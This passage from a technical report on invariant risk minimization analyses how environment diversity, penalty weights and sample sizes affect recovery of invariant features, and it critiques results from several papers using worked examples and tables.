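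The table applies this to variations on the earlier example with two spurious features, all with variance 1.

| Spurious means | $E$ | Rank of $\mathcal F$ | Eigenvalues of $\mathcal F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,1),(2,-1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 and 4 |
| $(2,1),(2,-1),(2,0)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 and 6 |
| $(2,1),(2,-1),(2,0),(2,5),(2,-3)$ | 5 | 1 | 0 and 176 |
| $(2,1),(2,-1),(2.1,0)$ | 3 | 2 | 0.02 and 6 |

The first spurious feature never changes across the five environments in the third row, so IRM can still use it, even though these environments look more diverse than the three in the last row. The eigenvalues also depend on the number of pairs. Copying every environment once multiplies $\mathcal F$ by four without adding information, so it makes sense to compare eigenvalues only between sets with the same number of environments.

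Proposition 4.4 of the paper considers subspaces $V$ of dimension $d_c$ for which the whole conditional distribution of the label, given the part of the observation in $V$, is the same in all environments. If $\mathcal F$ has rank $d_s$, then "generically" the subspace of invariant features is the only such subspace.

For the proof, let the columns of $Q$ be an orthonormal basis of $V$, and let $Q_B$ be the part of $Q$ that acts on the spurious features. If $Q_B=0$, then $V$ is the invariant subspace. Otherwise, because $\mathcal F$ has full rank, the vector $r_e=Q_B^\top\mu_e$ differs between at least two environments. The conditional distribution of the label should then differ too, unless the effects of the change cancel. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed $Q_B$, these cancellations occur only on a measure-zero set of parameters, which "generically" excludes.

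As stated, the exception leaves a small gap. There are infinitely many choices of $Q_B$, and infinitely many sets of measure zero can add up to something larger. Under the assumptions of the proposition, however, a direct calculation (not in the paper) shows that no cancellation is possible. Given the label, the features $Q^\top X$ are Gaussian with mean $a_eY$ and a covariance $M$ that is the same in every environment, where $a_e$ is $r_e$ plus a constant vector. The label given these features then has variance $s_e$ and coefficients $\beta_e$ with

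$$\frac1{s_e}=\frac1{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}+a_e^\top M^{-1}a_e,\qquad \beta_e=s_e\,M^{-1}a_e .$$

If $s_e$ and $\beta_e$ match in two environments, then $a_e$ matches too, and therefore so does $r_e$. The result depends on the spurious noise having the same variance in every environment. In the counterexample to the $d_s+1$ threshold in the classification model, the variances differed, and cancellation occurred over a range of variances.

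Every difference between two means is a combination of the $E-1$ differences from the first mean, so the rank of $\mathcal F$ is at most $E-1$ (Remark 4.5). Full rank therefore takes at least $d_s+1$ environments, but $d_s+1$ environments don't guarantee it, as the second row of the table shows.

Full rank is sufficient but not necessary for IRM to succeed. For example, if the two environments have means $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, the matrix has rank 1 while $d_s=2$, and a subspace spanned by the second spurious feature alone would pass the test of Proposition 4.4. But that feature is pure noise in both environments, so it doesn't improve prediction, and IRM still selects the optimal invariant predictor.

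Fewer environments can also be enough when the learner only has to choose among given variables. By default, Zhou and colleagues used 4 environments and 20 features in their synthetic experiments, and 4 of the features were invariant. The rank of $\mathcal F$ is then at most 3, far below the 16 spurious dimensions. Yet when they raised the separation between environments from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of selected features that were invariant rose from 20% to 100%. Each feature was a separate coordinate, so the method only had to compare sets of coordinates, not every possible mixture of them.

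*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for this easier problem. A variable is spurious if it correlates, in the pooled data, with the noise in the label. The paper's method can recover the true coefficients if, for every set of variables that includes a spurious one, the least-squares coefficients on that set differ between at least two environments. The number of sets to check is finite, and two environments can be enough.

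### A large difference in one coordinate

Zhou and colleagues also use a simpler measure of diversity, a single number $\gamma$, which in their regression model is the largest difference between two environments in any one coordinate of $\mu_e$. They note in Remark 2.4 that a large $\gamma$ does not ensure that the environments vary in every spurious direction. For example, the means $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ give a $\gamma$ of 2 because they differ by 2 in the second coordinate, but the first coordinate doesn't vary. Their results on sample size therefore also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least a constant times $\gamma^2$.

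Checking every coordinate separately can miss a combination of features whose mean doesn't change. Rotating the two spurious features by 45 degrees changes their means to $(0.71,2.12)$ in one environment and $(2.12,0.71)$ in the other. Each feature's mean now differs by 1.41 between environments, but the sum of the two features has the same mean in both and is as useful a shortcut as before.

This affects the diagnostic that Zhou and colleagues suggest for real data. For each feature, one computes the correlation with the label in every environment and takes the range. The diagnostic is the median of these ranges. In the example with one invariant feature, the rotation raises the median from 0 to 0.33, although a linear learner can undo the rotation and so faces the same problem. Zhou and colleagues intend the measure for features that line up with the coordinates or for learned representations,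 and they recommend the eigenvalues of $\mathcal F$ for rotated data. In a learned representation, though, it is hard to know whether the features line up with the coordinates.

Their experiments on images compare a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting on three datasets: Colored MNIST, CelebA (photos of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut) and Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds). These are the accuracies for the worst-performing group:

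| Dataset | ERM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, low diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 54% | 76% | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | 76% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 84% | 74% | 86% |

Zhou and colleagues read this as support for the role of diversity, but it is weak support for invariance learning in particular, because ERM, which ignores the environment labels, gains about as much as IRM or more. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the high-diversity setting also lowered the strength of the shared shortcut from 0.9 to 0, which makes the task easier for any method. Zhou and colleagues do say that this is only a proxy for $\gamma$. On Colored MNIST, low diversity means $\gamma=0$, so the two training environments have the same distribution. By the mixture argument, the second environment then adds no constraint, so IRM's 7-point lead over ERM must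 come from something else, such as tuning or regularization.

### A third environment that is almost redundant

The last row of the table is one of a family. Add to the environments with means $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ a third with mean $(2+\delta,0)$. The three differences are $(0,2)$, $(-\delta,1)$ and $(-\delta,-1)$, which gives

$$\mathcal F=\begin{pmatrix}2\delta^2&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $\delta$ between $-2$ and 2, the largest coordinate difference stays at 2, so $\gamma$ doesn't change as the third environment gets closer to being redundant, but the smallest eigenvalue, $2\delta^2$, shrinks toward zero.

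At $\delta=0$, IRM fails even with three environments for two spurious dimensions. The third mean is the average of the other two, which violates Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-degeneracy condition that no mean may lie in the affine hull of the others. A mixture of the first two environments would have two separate clouds of points for each label, but the third environment has a single cloud halfway between them. The third environment's distribution is therefore new, but it adds no constraint because the best coefficient on the first spurious feature is 4 there too. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) makes a similar point about a different criterion, which requires a predictor's squared error to be the same at every level of its prediction. Under that criterion, each environment adds one restriction on the coefficients, but different distributions alone do not guarantee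 identification.

For $\delta\neq0$, consider a predictor with log-odds $wz_c+v_1u_1+v_2u_2$, where $z_c$ is the invariant feature with mean 1 and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the spurious ones. It is feasible when its variance is twice its mean for positive labels in every environment. The variance is the same everywhere, so the three means must be equal:

$$w+2v_1+v_2\;=\;w+2v_1-v_2\;=\;w+(2+\delta)v_1 .$$

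The first equality gives $v_2=0$ and the second gives $\delta v_1=0$. So any non-zero $\delta$ leaves only the optimal invariant predictor $2z_c$ and the predictor that always outputs zero. With unlimited data and the exact constraint, the third environment is as useful at $\delta=0.001$ as at $\delta=1$.

### The penalty weight that a small difference requires

The size of $\delta$ matters a great deal under the IRMv1 penalty. The following calculation, which is not from any of the papers, compares the invariant predictor $2z_c$ with the spurious predictor $2z_c+4u_1$, using logistic loss with natural logarithms and unlimited data.

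The invariant predictor has a risk of 0.356 in each environment, or 1.069 in total, and no penalty. The spurious predictor has a total risk of only about 0.10 and no penalty in the first two environments. In the third, its log-odds have mean $10+4\delta$ for positive labels and variance 20, so they are slightly too small for $\delta>0$. Scaling them up would lower the risk, and for small $\delta$ the gradient is about $-0.021\,\delta$. The two scores are therefore approximately

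$$\text{invariant: }1.07,\qquad\text{spurious: }0.10+0.00045\,\lambda\,\delta^2 .$$

The spurious predictor's risk advantage stays near 0.97 as $\delta$ shrinks, but its penalty shrinks with $\delta^2$, so it has the better score unless $\lambda$ exceeds about $2{,}100/\delta^2$.

Numerical integration without the small-$\delta$ approximation gives:

| $\delta$ | Smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ | Total risk of spurious predictor | Its squared gradient | $\lambda$ at which the scores are equal |
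|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.096 | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ | 320,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.102 | $4.3\times10^{-8}$ | 22,000,000 |

Making $\delta$ ten times smaller multiplies the required $\lambda$ by 69. This factor is below 100 because the approximation is still rough at $\delta=0.1$, but it approaches 100 as $\delta$ shrinks.

At $\delta=0.1$ and $\lambda=100{,}000$, the spurious predictor scores 0.40. IRMv1 may select a third predictor that scores lower than either of the two compared here, but whichever it selects must score at most 0.40, so its total risk is also at most 0.40. Every predictor that ignores the spurious features has a total risk of at least 1.069, so the selected predictor must use them.

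The constants are this large because the spurious predictor is confident and nearly always right, so few examples contribute to the gradient of the logistic loss. The sign of $\delta$ matters for the same reason. At $\delta=1$ the third mean is $(3,0)$, and the spurious predictor beats the invariant one up to a $\lambda$ of about 200,000. At $\delta=-1$ the third mean is $(1,0)$. The shortcut is weaker there than in the other environments, so the spurious predictor is overconfident and loses to the invariant one once $\lambda$ exceeds about 51. The matrix $\mathcal F$ is the same in both cases, so even its smallest eigenvalue is an incomplete guide to how much an environment helps IRMv1. Anyone choosing where to collect more data should look for places where the suspected shortcut is weaker.

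As $\lambda$ rises, the lowest-scoring predictor loses most of its weight on the spurious feature in a single jump. In the limit of small $\delta$, its weight on $u_1$ drops from about 3.8 to about 0.02 at a $\lambda$ of roughly $3{,}300/\delta^2$. The jump occurs because less confident predictors have larger gradients, so the squared gradient first rises and then falls along the path from the spurious to the invariant predictor. The weight doesn't reach zero at any finite $\lambda$, since a tiny weight on $u_1$ lowers the risk in proportion to the weight and raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. In the same limit, a predictor close to the spurious one remains a local minimum for every $\lambda$. Gradient descent that starts from the ERM solution can therefore stay there however large $\lambda$ is, which may be part of the reason Rosenfeld and colleagues found that training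 often collapsed to ERM.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, arrive at a similar picture with methods from the physics of phase transitions. They expand training objectives around the point where the model gives a feature no weight. Some invariance penalties, such as those that match the average features across environments, contribute a quadratic term to this expansion. In a simple model with one feature, such a penalty removes the feature completely at a finite strength

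$$\lambda_c=\frac{a^2/\kappa-\kappa}{s},$$

where $a$ is the average product of the feature and the label, $\kappa$ is the weight-decay coefficient and $s$ measures how sensitive the feature is to the environment. If $s$ grows with the squared difference between environments, as the entries of $\mathcal F$ do, the critical strength is again of order $1/\delta^2$. The IRMv1 penalty has no quadratic term. Wang and colleagues predict that it shrinks a feature without eliminating it, possibly with non-monotonic paths and sharp drops at large strengths, and they observed non-monotonic paths in their experiments.

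The method of Fan and colleagues minimizes the total squared error plus a penalty on correlations between the errors and the selected variables. Their guarantees hold once the weight of this penalty exceeds a critical value. If the least-squares coefficients differ between environments only by order $\delta$, the penalty on a spurious set of variables is of order $\delta^2$, so the critical weight should also grow like $1/\delta^2$.

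The formula of Wang and colleagues suggests why a very large $\lambda$ is risky in practice, even though it would work with unlimited data and perfectly invariant features. A quadratic penalty removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature only if the shortcut has the lower critical strength. Real features are seldom perfectly stable, so if the environments barely differ in the shortcut and also differ a little in the stable feature, the penalty may remove the stable feature first.

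## How much data small differences between environments require

The theorems on environment counts assume unlimited data. In practice, a learner has only estimates of each environment's coefficients, so it can't use differences much smaller than the errors in those estimates.

### The standard-error argument

Suppose that a regression coefficient differs by $\delta$ between two environments with $n$ samples each. The estimate in environment $e$ has a standard error of about $s_e/\sqrt n$, where $s_e^2$ is the residual variance divided by the variance of the input. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/n}$. A conventional test, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, needs $\delta$ to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the sample size gives

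$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The table applies this to the two-input example of Arjovsky and colleagues. The regression uses only the spurious input $X_2$, and the first environment has $\sigma^2=10$.

| $\sigma^2$ in the second environment | Difference in the coefficient | Samples needed per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 0.0041 | 40,000 |
| 10.1 | 0.00045 | 3.5 million |
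| 10.01 | 0.000045 | 350 million |

If two distributions differ smoothly by a small amount $\delta$, each sample provides information of order $\delta^2$ about which of them produced it. With $n$ samples, no test does much better than guessing when $n\delta^2$ is far below 1. The number of samples needed therefore grows at least as fast as $1/\delta^2$, and a better test can improve the constant but not this rate.

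With too little data, more subsets of variables pass the test used in invariant causal prediction, so fewer variables are common to all of them. The method can then select no variables, as Fan and colleagues point out. IRM instead takes the lowest-risk predictor that looks feasible, so it uses the spurious feature when a difference between environments goes undetected.

A particular method can also need far more data than the best test. For the previous section's almost redundant third environment, with spurious mean $(2+\delta,0)$, comparing the means directly takes about 1,200 samples per environment when $\delta=0.1$. The IRMv1 penalty squares an estimated gradient, which turns sampling noise into a positive bias. By a calculation not in any of the papers, this bias totals about $0.80/n$ for the invariant predictor but only $0.15/n$ for the more confident spurious one. The true penalty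 on the spurious predictor is $3.0\times10^{-6}$, so below roughly 200,000 samples per environment the invariant predictor has the larger estimated penalty on average, and no penalty weight can correct that. For $\delta=0.01$, this threshold is about 15 million. Multiplying the gradients of two separate batches, instead of squaring one gradient, removes the bias but leaves random error of about the same size.

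### A threshold for recovering the invariant subspace

Zhou and colleagues try to find the best rate at which any method could recover the subspace $V$ spanned by the invariant features in their linear-Gaussian regression model. The separation $\gamma$ is again the largest difference between two environments in any coordinate of $\mu_e$. They measure the error of an estimate $\hat V$ by $\operatorname{dist}(\hat V,V)$, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the matrices that project onto $\hat V$ and $V$.

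In this report's notation, Theorem 4.15 defines a critical number of samples per environment,

$$n^*=C_0\,\frac{d_c\,d_s}{E\,\gamma^2},$$

where the paper writes $k$ for $d_c$ and $d-k$ for $d_s$. The theorem has two halves:

- If $n>2n^*$, some estimator has an expected squared distance of at most $C_1\,d_cd_s/(nE\gamma^2)$.
- If $n<n^*/2$, every estimator has an expected squared distance above a fixed constant for at least one distribution in the model.

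The constants depend on the noise level and on how well conditioned the covariance matrices are. Halving the separation quadruples the data required, as in the standard-error argument. The product $d_cd_s$ is the number of parameters needed to specify a $d_c$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. For example, a line through the origin in three dimensions takes two parameters.

The smallest number of environments that satisfies the theorem's conditions is $E=d_s+1$. The formula's factor $d_s/E$ is then close to 1, so $n^*$ is about $C_0\,d_c/\gamma^2$. More spurious dimensions would therefore require more environments but hardly any more samples from each.

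The proof starts from the claim that two candidate subspaces a small distance $\rho$ apart produce data distributions whose divergence is of order $\gamma^2\rho^2$ per sample. All $N=nE$ samples together therefore provide information of order $N\gamma^2$ about which of many well-separated subspaces is the true one. The number of such candidates is exponential in $d_cd_s$, so identifying one requires information of order $d_cd_s$, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, maximum likelihood estimates each of the $d_cd_s$ parameters with a variance of order $1/(N\gamma^2)$, and these errors add up across the parameters.

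The theorem doesn't establish a sudden jump, although Zhou and colleagues call the result a phase transition. The upper bound falls smoothly as $1/n$. The proof doesn't specify the constants in the theorem's two halves, so it doesn't show that the same $C_0$ works for both. The upper bound also doesn't apply to IRM, because it only requires that some estimator succeed, possibly one too slow to run.

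### What the theorem assumes

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The invariance gap measures how much the label's conditional distribution, given the features in a candidate subspace, varies between environments. Zhou and colleagues assume that this gap grows at least quadratically as the candidate subspace moves away from the true one. They also assume that the likelihood behaves regularly near the true subspace and that $\gamma$ exceeds some fixed $\gamma_0>0$, which fits poorly with a result about small separations. They state that the related minimax theorem does not derive the regularity conditions in general. The proof of Theorem 4.15 covers the key claim about the divergence in one line.

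The theorem also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the environment-difference matrix $\mathcal F$ is at least a constant times $\gamma^2$. Zhou and colleagues add that the same argument gives a more general rate, with $1/\lambda_{\min}(\mathcal F)$ in place of $1/\gamma^2$.

This general form can't be right as it stands. Splitting every environment into random halves quadruples $\mathcal F$ without adding data, so the formula would promise a fourfold reduction in error for nothing. The information that the data contain about a spurious direction $u$ is of order

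$$n\sum_{e}\big(u^\top(\mu_e-\bar\mu)\big)^2=\frac nE\,u^\top\mathcal F u,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $\mu_e$. For a rate that counts all $nE$ samples, one should therefore divide $\mathcal F$ by $E^2$, which turns it into the covariance matrix of the $\mu_e$ across environments.

The same problem affects the theorem itself when there are many environments. Suppose there are 100 environments, two invariant features and one spurious feature. In 99 environments the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, and in the last one $\mu_e=\gamma$. The eigenvalue condition holds easily, since $\mathcal F=99\gamma^2$. The label depends on only one direction in the invariant subspace, so in the 99 similar environments the other invariant direction is pure noise and looks exactly like the spurious feature. Only the last environment's $n$ samples distinguish the two, so the error depends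 on $n\gamma^2$, while the theorem's bound depends on $100\,n\gamma^2$. The stated rate is plausible if the environments are spread out fairly evenly, but the assumption doesn't ensure this.

The example also shows that recovering the whole invariant subspace is harder than predicting the label. Only one direction in the subspace matters for prediction. Call the unit vector in that direction $a$. In the model as written, one environment is enough to find it, whatever the separation, because

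$$aa^\top=b_eb_e^\top-\operatorname{Var}(Y)\,(\Sigma_e-I),\qquad b_e=\mathbb E[X^eY^e],\quad \Sigma_e=\mathbb E[X^eX^{e\top}].$$

With a single invariant feature, $a$ spans the entire invariant subspace, so this formula contradicts the theorem's lower bound. It works only because the model fixes the total variance of each invariant feature at 1 and the variance of each spurious feature, given the label, also at 1. Nobody would know this about real data. A lower bound of order $1/\gamma^2$ is more believable when these variances are unknown, but the proof doesn't treat that case. (Neither this formula nor the two objections above are in the paper.)

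### The diversity experiments

Zhou and colleagues also varied three factors other than the separation in their synthetic experiments, which by default had 4 invariant features among 20. Accuracy is again the share of selected features that are invariant. Each row of the table shows the results of changing one factor, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Factor | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
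|---|---|---|---|
| Separation $\gamma$ | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples $n$ | 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Number of invariant features | 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing 4 of 20 features at random also gives an accuracy of 0.20 on average, so at $\gamma=0.1$ the method learned nothing.

Increasing the separation produced the largest gain, but the comparison is uneven. If $n\gamma^2$ is what matters, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 is equivalent to collecting 36 times as much data, while the second row has only ten times as much. The rows also start from different accuracies.

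Theorem 4.15 doesn't cover these experiments, because four environments are too few to give $\mathcal F$ full rank. A simpler result in the paper's appendix fits better, because each feature here is a separate coordinate. Proposition F.7 concerns a screening method that computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and keeps the features for which it varies least. If the ranges of these correlations differ by at least $\Delta$ between spurious and invariant features, the method succeeds with probability $1-\eta$ once every environment has at least about

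$$\frac{\log(dE/\eta)}{\Delta^2}$$

samples, up to a constant. This is the standard-error argument again, with a logarithm because all $dE$ estimated correlations must be accurate at once. The number of features hardly matters here, whereas in Theorem 4.15 the requirement grows with $d_cd_s$.

Sampling noise explains results like the one at $\gamma=0.1$. With 200 samples per environment, a feature that is unrelated to the label in all four environments still has estimated correlations with an average range of about 0.15. A true range of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from this noise. With 2,000 samples per environment, the average range from noise falls to about 0.05.

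For Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues use the difference between the two environments' colour-flip rates as a stand-in for $\gamma$. The table lists accuracy in a new environment, then accuracy for the worst-performing group.

| Difference in flip rates | Training images | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2,000 | 82.0%, 54.0% | 83.5%, 61.0% |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 88.5%, 69.0% | 90.0%, 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 92.0%, 76.0% | 94.5%, 84.0% |

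Accuracy is higher in the middle row than in the first, even though it used half the data, so greater diversity made up for fewer images. But ERM again gained almost as much as IRM. The accuracies exceed the 75% ceiling of the original Colored MNIST task, so this version evidently has less label noise.

More data had a similar effect on both methods. At a difference of 0.4, going from 500 to 2,000 images raised IRM from 72% to 91% and ERM from 69% to 90%. IRM's lead shrank from 3 points to 1. A network that saw only greyscale images improved from 82% to 93%, so much of the improvement came from learning to recognize digits.

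None of these results directly tests the $1/\gamma^2$ rate. A direct test would require pairs of settings with the same $n\gamma^2$ but different $\gamma$, such as 2,000 images at 0.4 and 500 images at 0.8. If the rate is correct, the accuracies should match, except for the part that depends on learning the digits.

The measures used for the real datasets aren't the formal $\gamma$ either. One is Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic, the median range of the features' correlations with the label, which they compute here on learned features. On Colored MNIST it is 0.12 when both environments have the same flip rate and 0.45 in the high-diversity setting. The first value is above zero partly because a range of noisy estimates is always positive. The diagnostic should use features from an ERM model, because IRM training suppresses the variation that the diagnostic is meant to detect. In one IRM run,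 the diagnostic fell from 0.040 at epoch 5 to 0.011 at epoch 29, although the environments hadn't changed.

Zhou and colleagues suggest putting this diagnostic into the formula for $n^*$ to decide whether to collect more samples or more diverse environments. Since the constant $C_0$ is unknown, the formula can be used to compare two data collection plans but not to determine whether a given number of samples, such as 5,000, is enough.

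### IRM with slack in the constraint

With finite data, even the correct predictor seldom satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. Ahuja and colleagues therefore allow some slack. They minimize the risk over all predictors whose average squared gradient across the training environments is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ R(\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{e}\pi_e\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\le\varepsilon .$$

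Here $R$ is the overall risk and $\pi_e$ is the share of the data from environment $e$. At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the exact constraint for a single-output representation. The practical version replaces the risks and gradients with estimates.

Proposition 5 of the paper covers the linear regression model of Arjovsky and colleagues, for a finite set of candidate predictors that includes the target $v^\star$. Suppose that the total number of samples exceeds

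$$\frac{16\,L^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal H|}{\eta},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidates, $\eta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $L$ bounds the gradient for a single example. Then every solution with slack $\varepsilon/2$ is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $v^\star$. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which the current version corrects.

The number of samples grows like $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho=\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the distance. Estimating the regression coefficients to within $\rho$ takes only on the order of $1/\rho^2$ samples, because their errors are of order $1/\sqrt n$. With $L=1$, a million candidates and $\eta=0.05$, the formula gives 2.8 million samples for a distance of 0.1 and 28 billion for a distance of 0.01. The bound is probably loose, because the proof controls the error in the squared gradient with an inequality that holds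 for any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that the square of a small number is much less noisy than the number itself.

Assumption 7 specifies how much the environments must differ. Let $Q(x)$ be the matrix with columns $q_e=\Sigma_ex-c_e$, the vectors from the general-position condition. For every error $x=v-v^\star$ with $\|x\|^2\ge\varepsilon$, the smallest eigenvalue of $Q(x)Q(x)^\top$ must be at least $1/(4\pi_{\min})$, where $\pi_{\min}\le1$ is a constant such that every environment has at least a share $\pi_{\min}/E$ of the data. As noted earlier, this assumption implies general position of degree 1, which requires at least $2d$ environments.

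Unlike general position, this assumption requires the differences between environments to exceed a fixed amount, so the proposition gives no explicit rate for environments that are nearly alike. The same reasoning gives a rough rate. If the environments differ by $\delta$, a spurious predictor can have a penalty as small as order $\delta^2$, and $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than that penalty to exclude it. The formula then gives a sample size of order $1/\delta^4$, far more than the $1/\delta^2$ from the standard-error argument.

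The assumption also limits how accurate the estimate can become. Since $v^\star$ uses only invariant features, $v^{\star\top}c_e=0$ in every environment. Along the direction of $v^\star$, each $q_e$ therefore has a component of at most $M\|x\|$, where $M$ is the largest eigenvalue of any $\Sigma_e$. At $\|x\|^2=\varepsilon$, the smallest eigenvalue of $Q(x)Q(x)^\top$ is then at most $EM^2\varepsilon$, which is compatible with the assumption only if

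$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac1{4EM^2}.$$

With 40 environments and $M=1$, the proposition can't guarantee a distance below about 0.08, however much data there is. This bound is not in the paper, and it depends on the units of the features. But for any fixed set of environments in fixed units, the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate can't continue down to $\varepsilon=0$.

### Colored MNIST with more and more images

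Ahuja and colleagues showed how IRM improves with more data when the environments stay the same. They trained networks on 1,000 to 60,000 images from the original Colored MNIST task. In a second, "confounded" version, the colour depended on whether the label had been flipped, rather than on the label itself. The table gives the test errors, averaged over ten trials. In both versions, the best invariant classifier has an error of 25%.

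| Training images | ERM, original | IRM, original | ERM, confounded | IRM, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.1% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| 5,000 | 75.2% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 67.6% |
| 10,000 | 74.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| 30,000 | 69.9% | 49.6% | 67.3% | 47.0% |
| 60,000 | 72.0% | 32.8% | 67.6% | 44.9% |

Up to 5,000 images, IRM was no better than ERM. Its error then fell steadily, while ERM hardly improved.

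By the standard-error formula, about 200 images per environment are enough to tell an agreement rate of 90% from one of 80%, if one knows to look at colour. IRM needed many times more. One likely reason is that the network could memorize a few thousand images. Once it classifies every training image correctly and with high confidence, the risk and its gradient are close to zero in all environments, so the penalty is about the same whether or not the network uses colour. Linear models with far more samples than coefficients don't have this problem.

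Ahuja and colleagues also ran linear regressions with ten inputs and two training environments, far fewer than their theorem assumes. In the confounded version, the squared error of IRM's coefficients was 0.59 with 50 samples, against 1.48 for ERM, but both reached 0.07 with 2,000. They explain that ERM's bias in this setup is very small even with unlimited data. IRM also did slightly better with 50 samples when there was no spurious correlation (0.57 against 0.65), so at least part of its advantage with few samples may come from ordinary regularization.

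### Heterogeneity without an eigenvalue

The condition that Fan and colleagues impose on the environments allows the least-squares coefficients to differ by any non-zero amount, however small. They describe this condition as minimal for a method that uses only linear information. They also prove error bounds for finite samples, and show that a version that penalizes the number of variables selects the right ones even when there are more variables than samples.

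The size of the difference matters again when the method must estimate its penalty from data. For the correct set $S$ of variables, the true covariance between the prediction errors and each selected variable is zero. But each estimated covariance has a variance of order $1/n$, so the estimated penalty, a sum of squared covariances, is about $|S|E/n$. The true penalty on a spurious set is only of order $\delta^2$, as before. For a fixed number of variables and environments, the method can therefore distinguish the correct set from a spurious one only when $n$ is well above $1/\delta^2$. This is a rough calculation, not a theorem from the paper.

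### Two claims about distribution shift in general

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training environments help any learning method, including ERM. Their main theorem bounds the fraction of training environments in which an estimator's predictions are far from the correct labelling rule. With probability $1-\eta$, this fraction is supposed to be at most

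$$1-\frac{\alpha+\log2}{\log(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2E}},$$

where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between any two environments. The bound falls as $\alpha$ rises, which they read as a benefit of larger shifts.

The theorem can't be correct as stated. Since $\alpha$ is only an upper limit, one can choose a larger value without changing the data. Suppose 1,000 environments share one labelling rule and the estimator always predicts the opposite label, so it is wrong in every environment. With the largest $\alpha$ the theorem allows, the bound implies that, with 95% probability, the estimator is far off in at most 4% of them. The first part of the formula is essentially Fano's inequality, a standard lower bound on the error, but the theorem uses it in an upper bound.

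In the paper's regression experiment, ERM relies less on the spurious feature because the feature is noisier, which is a simpler explanation than shift. The experiment compares three environments, in which the noise in that feature has variances of 1 to 3, with thirty environments, in which it has variances of 1 to 30. By the paper's own approximation, the weight that ERM puts on the feature falls from 0.36 to 0.10, but a single environment with a variance of 30 would lower it to 0.03 with no shift at all. The same confound affects the Colored MNIST comparison. The colour agrees with the label in 90% and 50% of the images in one dataset and in 90% and 80% in the other, so the first dataset has both a larger shift and a weaker shortcut on average.

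These bounds leave out the number of samples per environment, which Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, tries to supply. The proposed requirement has the form

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{A}{\varepsilon^2E}+\frac B\varepsilon .$$

This formula resembles the rates above, but $\varepsilon$ is the target for the average excess training loss of ERM, not a difference between environments. The constant $A$ depends on the range of the loss and the confidence level, and $B$ depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the label noise. Adding environments reduces the first term, but the second sets a minimum number of samples per environment. With Zheng's illustrative constants and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the formula gives $3{,}684/E+100$, or about 470 samples in each of ten environments. But the derivation drops a positive term, and the underlying bound doesn't reach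 0.05 until each environment has about 930 samples.

The underlying bound has a more serious problem. The excess loss compares one shared classifier with the best classifier for each environment, and the proof wrongly assumes that the shared classifier fits the training data at least as well on average as classifiers fitted to each environment separately. If half of the environments reverse the labels of the other half, any shared classifier is wrong half the time, and collecting more samples from each environment doesn't help.

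## Which assumptions the environment count depends on

The lower bound for IRM leaves open whether another method could do better on the same data. That depends on how the environments differ. In the earlier example with one invariant feature and spurious means $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, no method can do better if all variances are 1.

Now let the spurious variance be 2 in the second environment. IRM still fails, as Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem implies. But within each class, the covariance matrix of the three features is $\operatorname{diag}(1,1,1)$ in the first environment and $\operatorname{diag}(1,2,2)$ in the second. Their difference is $\operatorname{diag}(0,1,1)$, which sends only the invariant feature's direction to zero. The two environments therefore contain enough information to identify the invariant feature. IRM fails because its constraint depends only on the best final classifier,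 so the lower bound here comes from the objective, whereas in the first case it came from the data.

### Comparing the features themselves

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, turn this idea into a family of algorithms for the linear-Gaussian model. Write the observation as $x=S_cz_c+S_sz_e$, where $S_c$ and $S_s$ mix the invariant and spurious features. For the positive examples, the means $\bar x_e$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_e$ of two environments then differ by

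$$\bar x_e-\bar x_{e'}=S_s(\mu_e-\mu_{e'}),\qquad \Sigma_e-\Sigma_{e'}=(\sigma_e^2-\sigma_{e'}^2)\,S_sS_s^\top .$$

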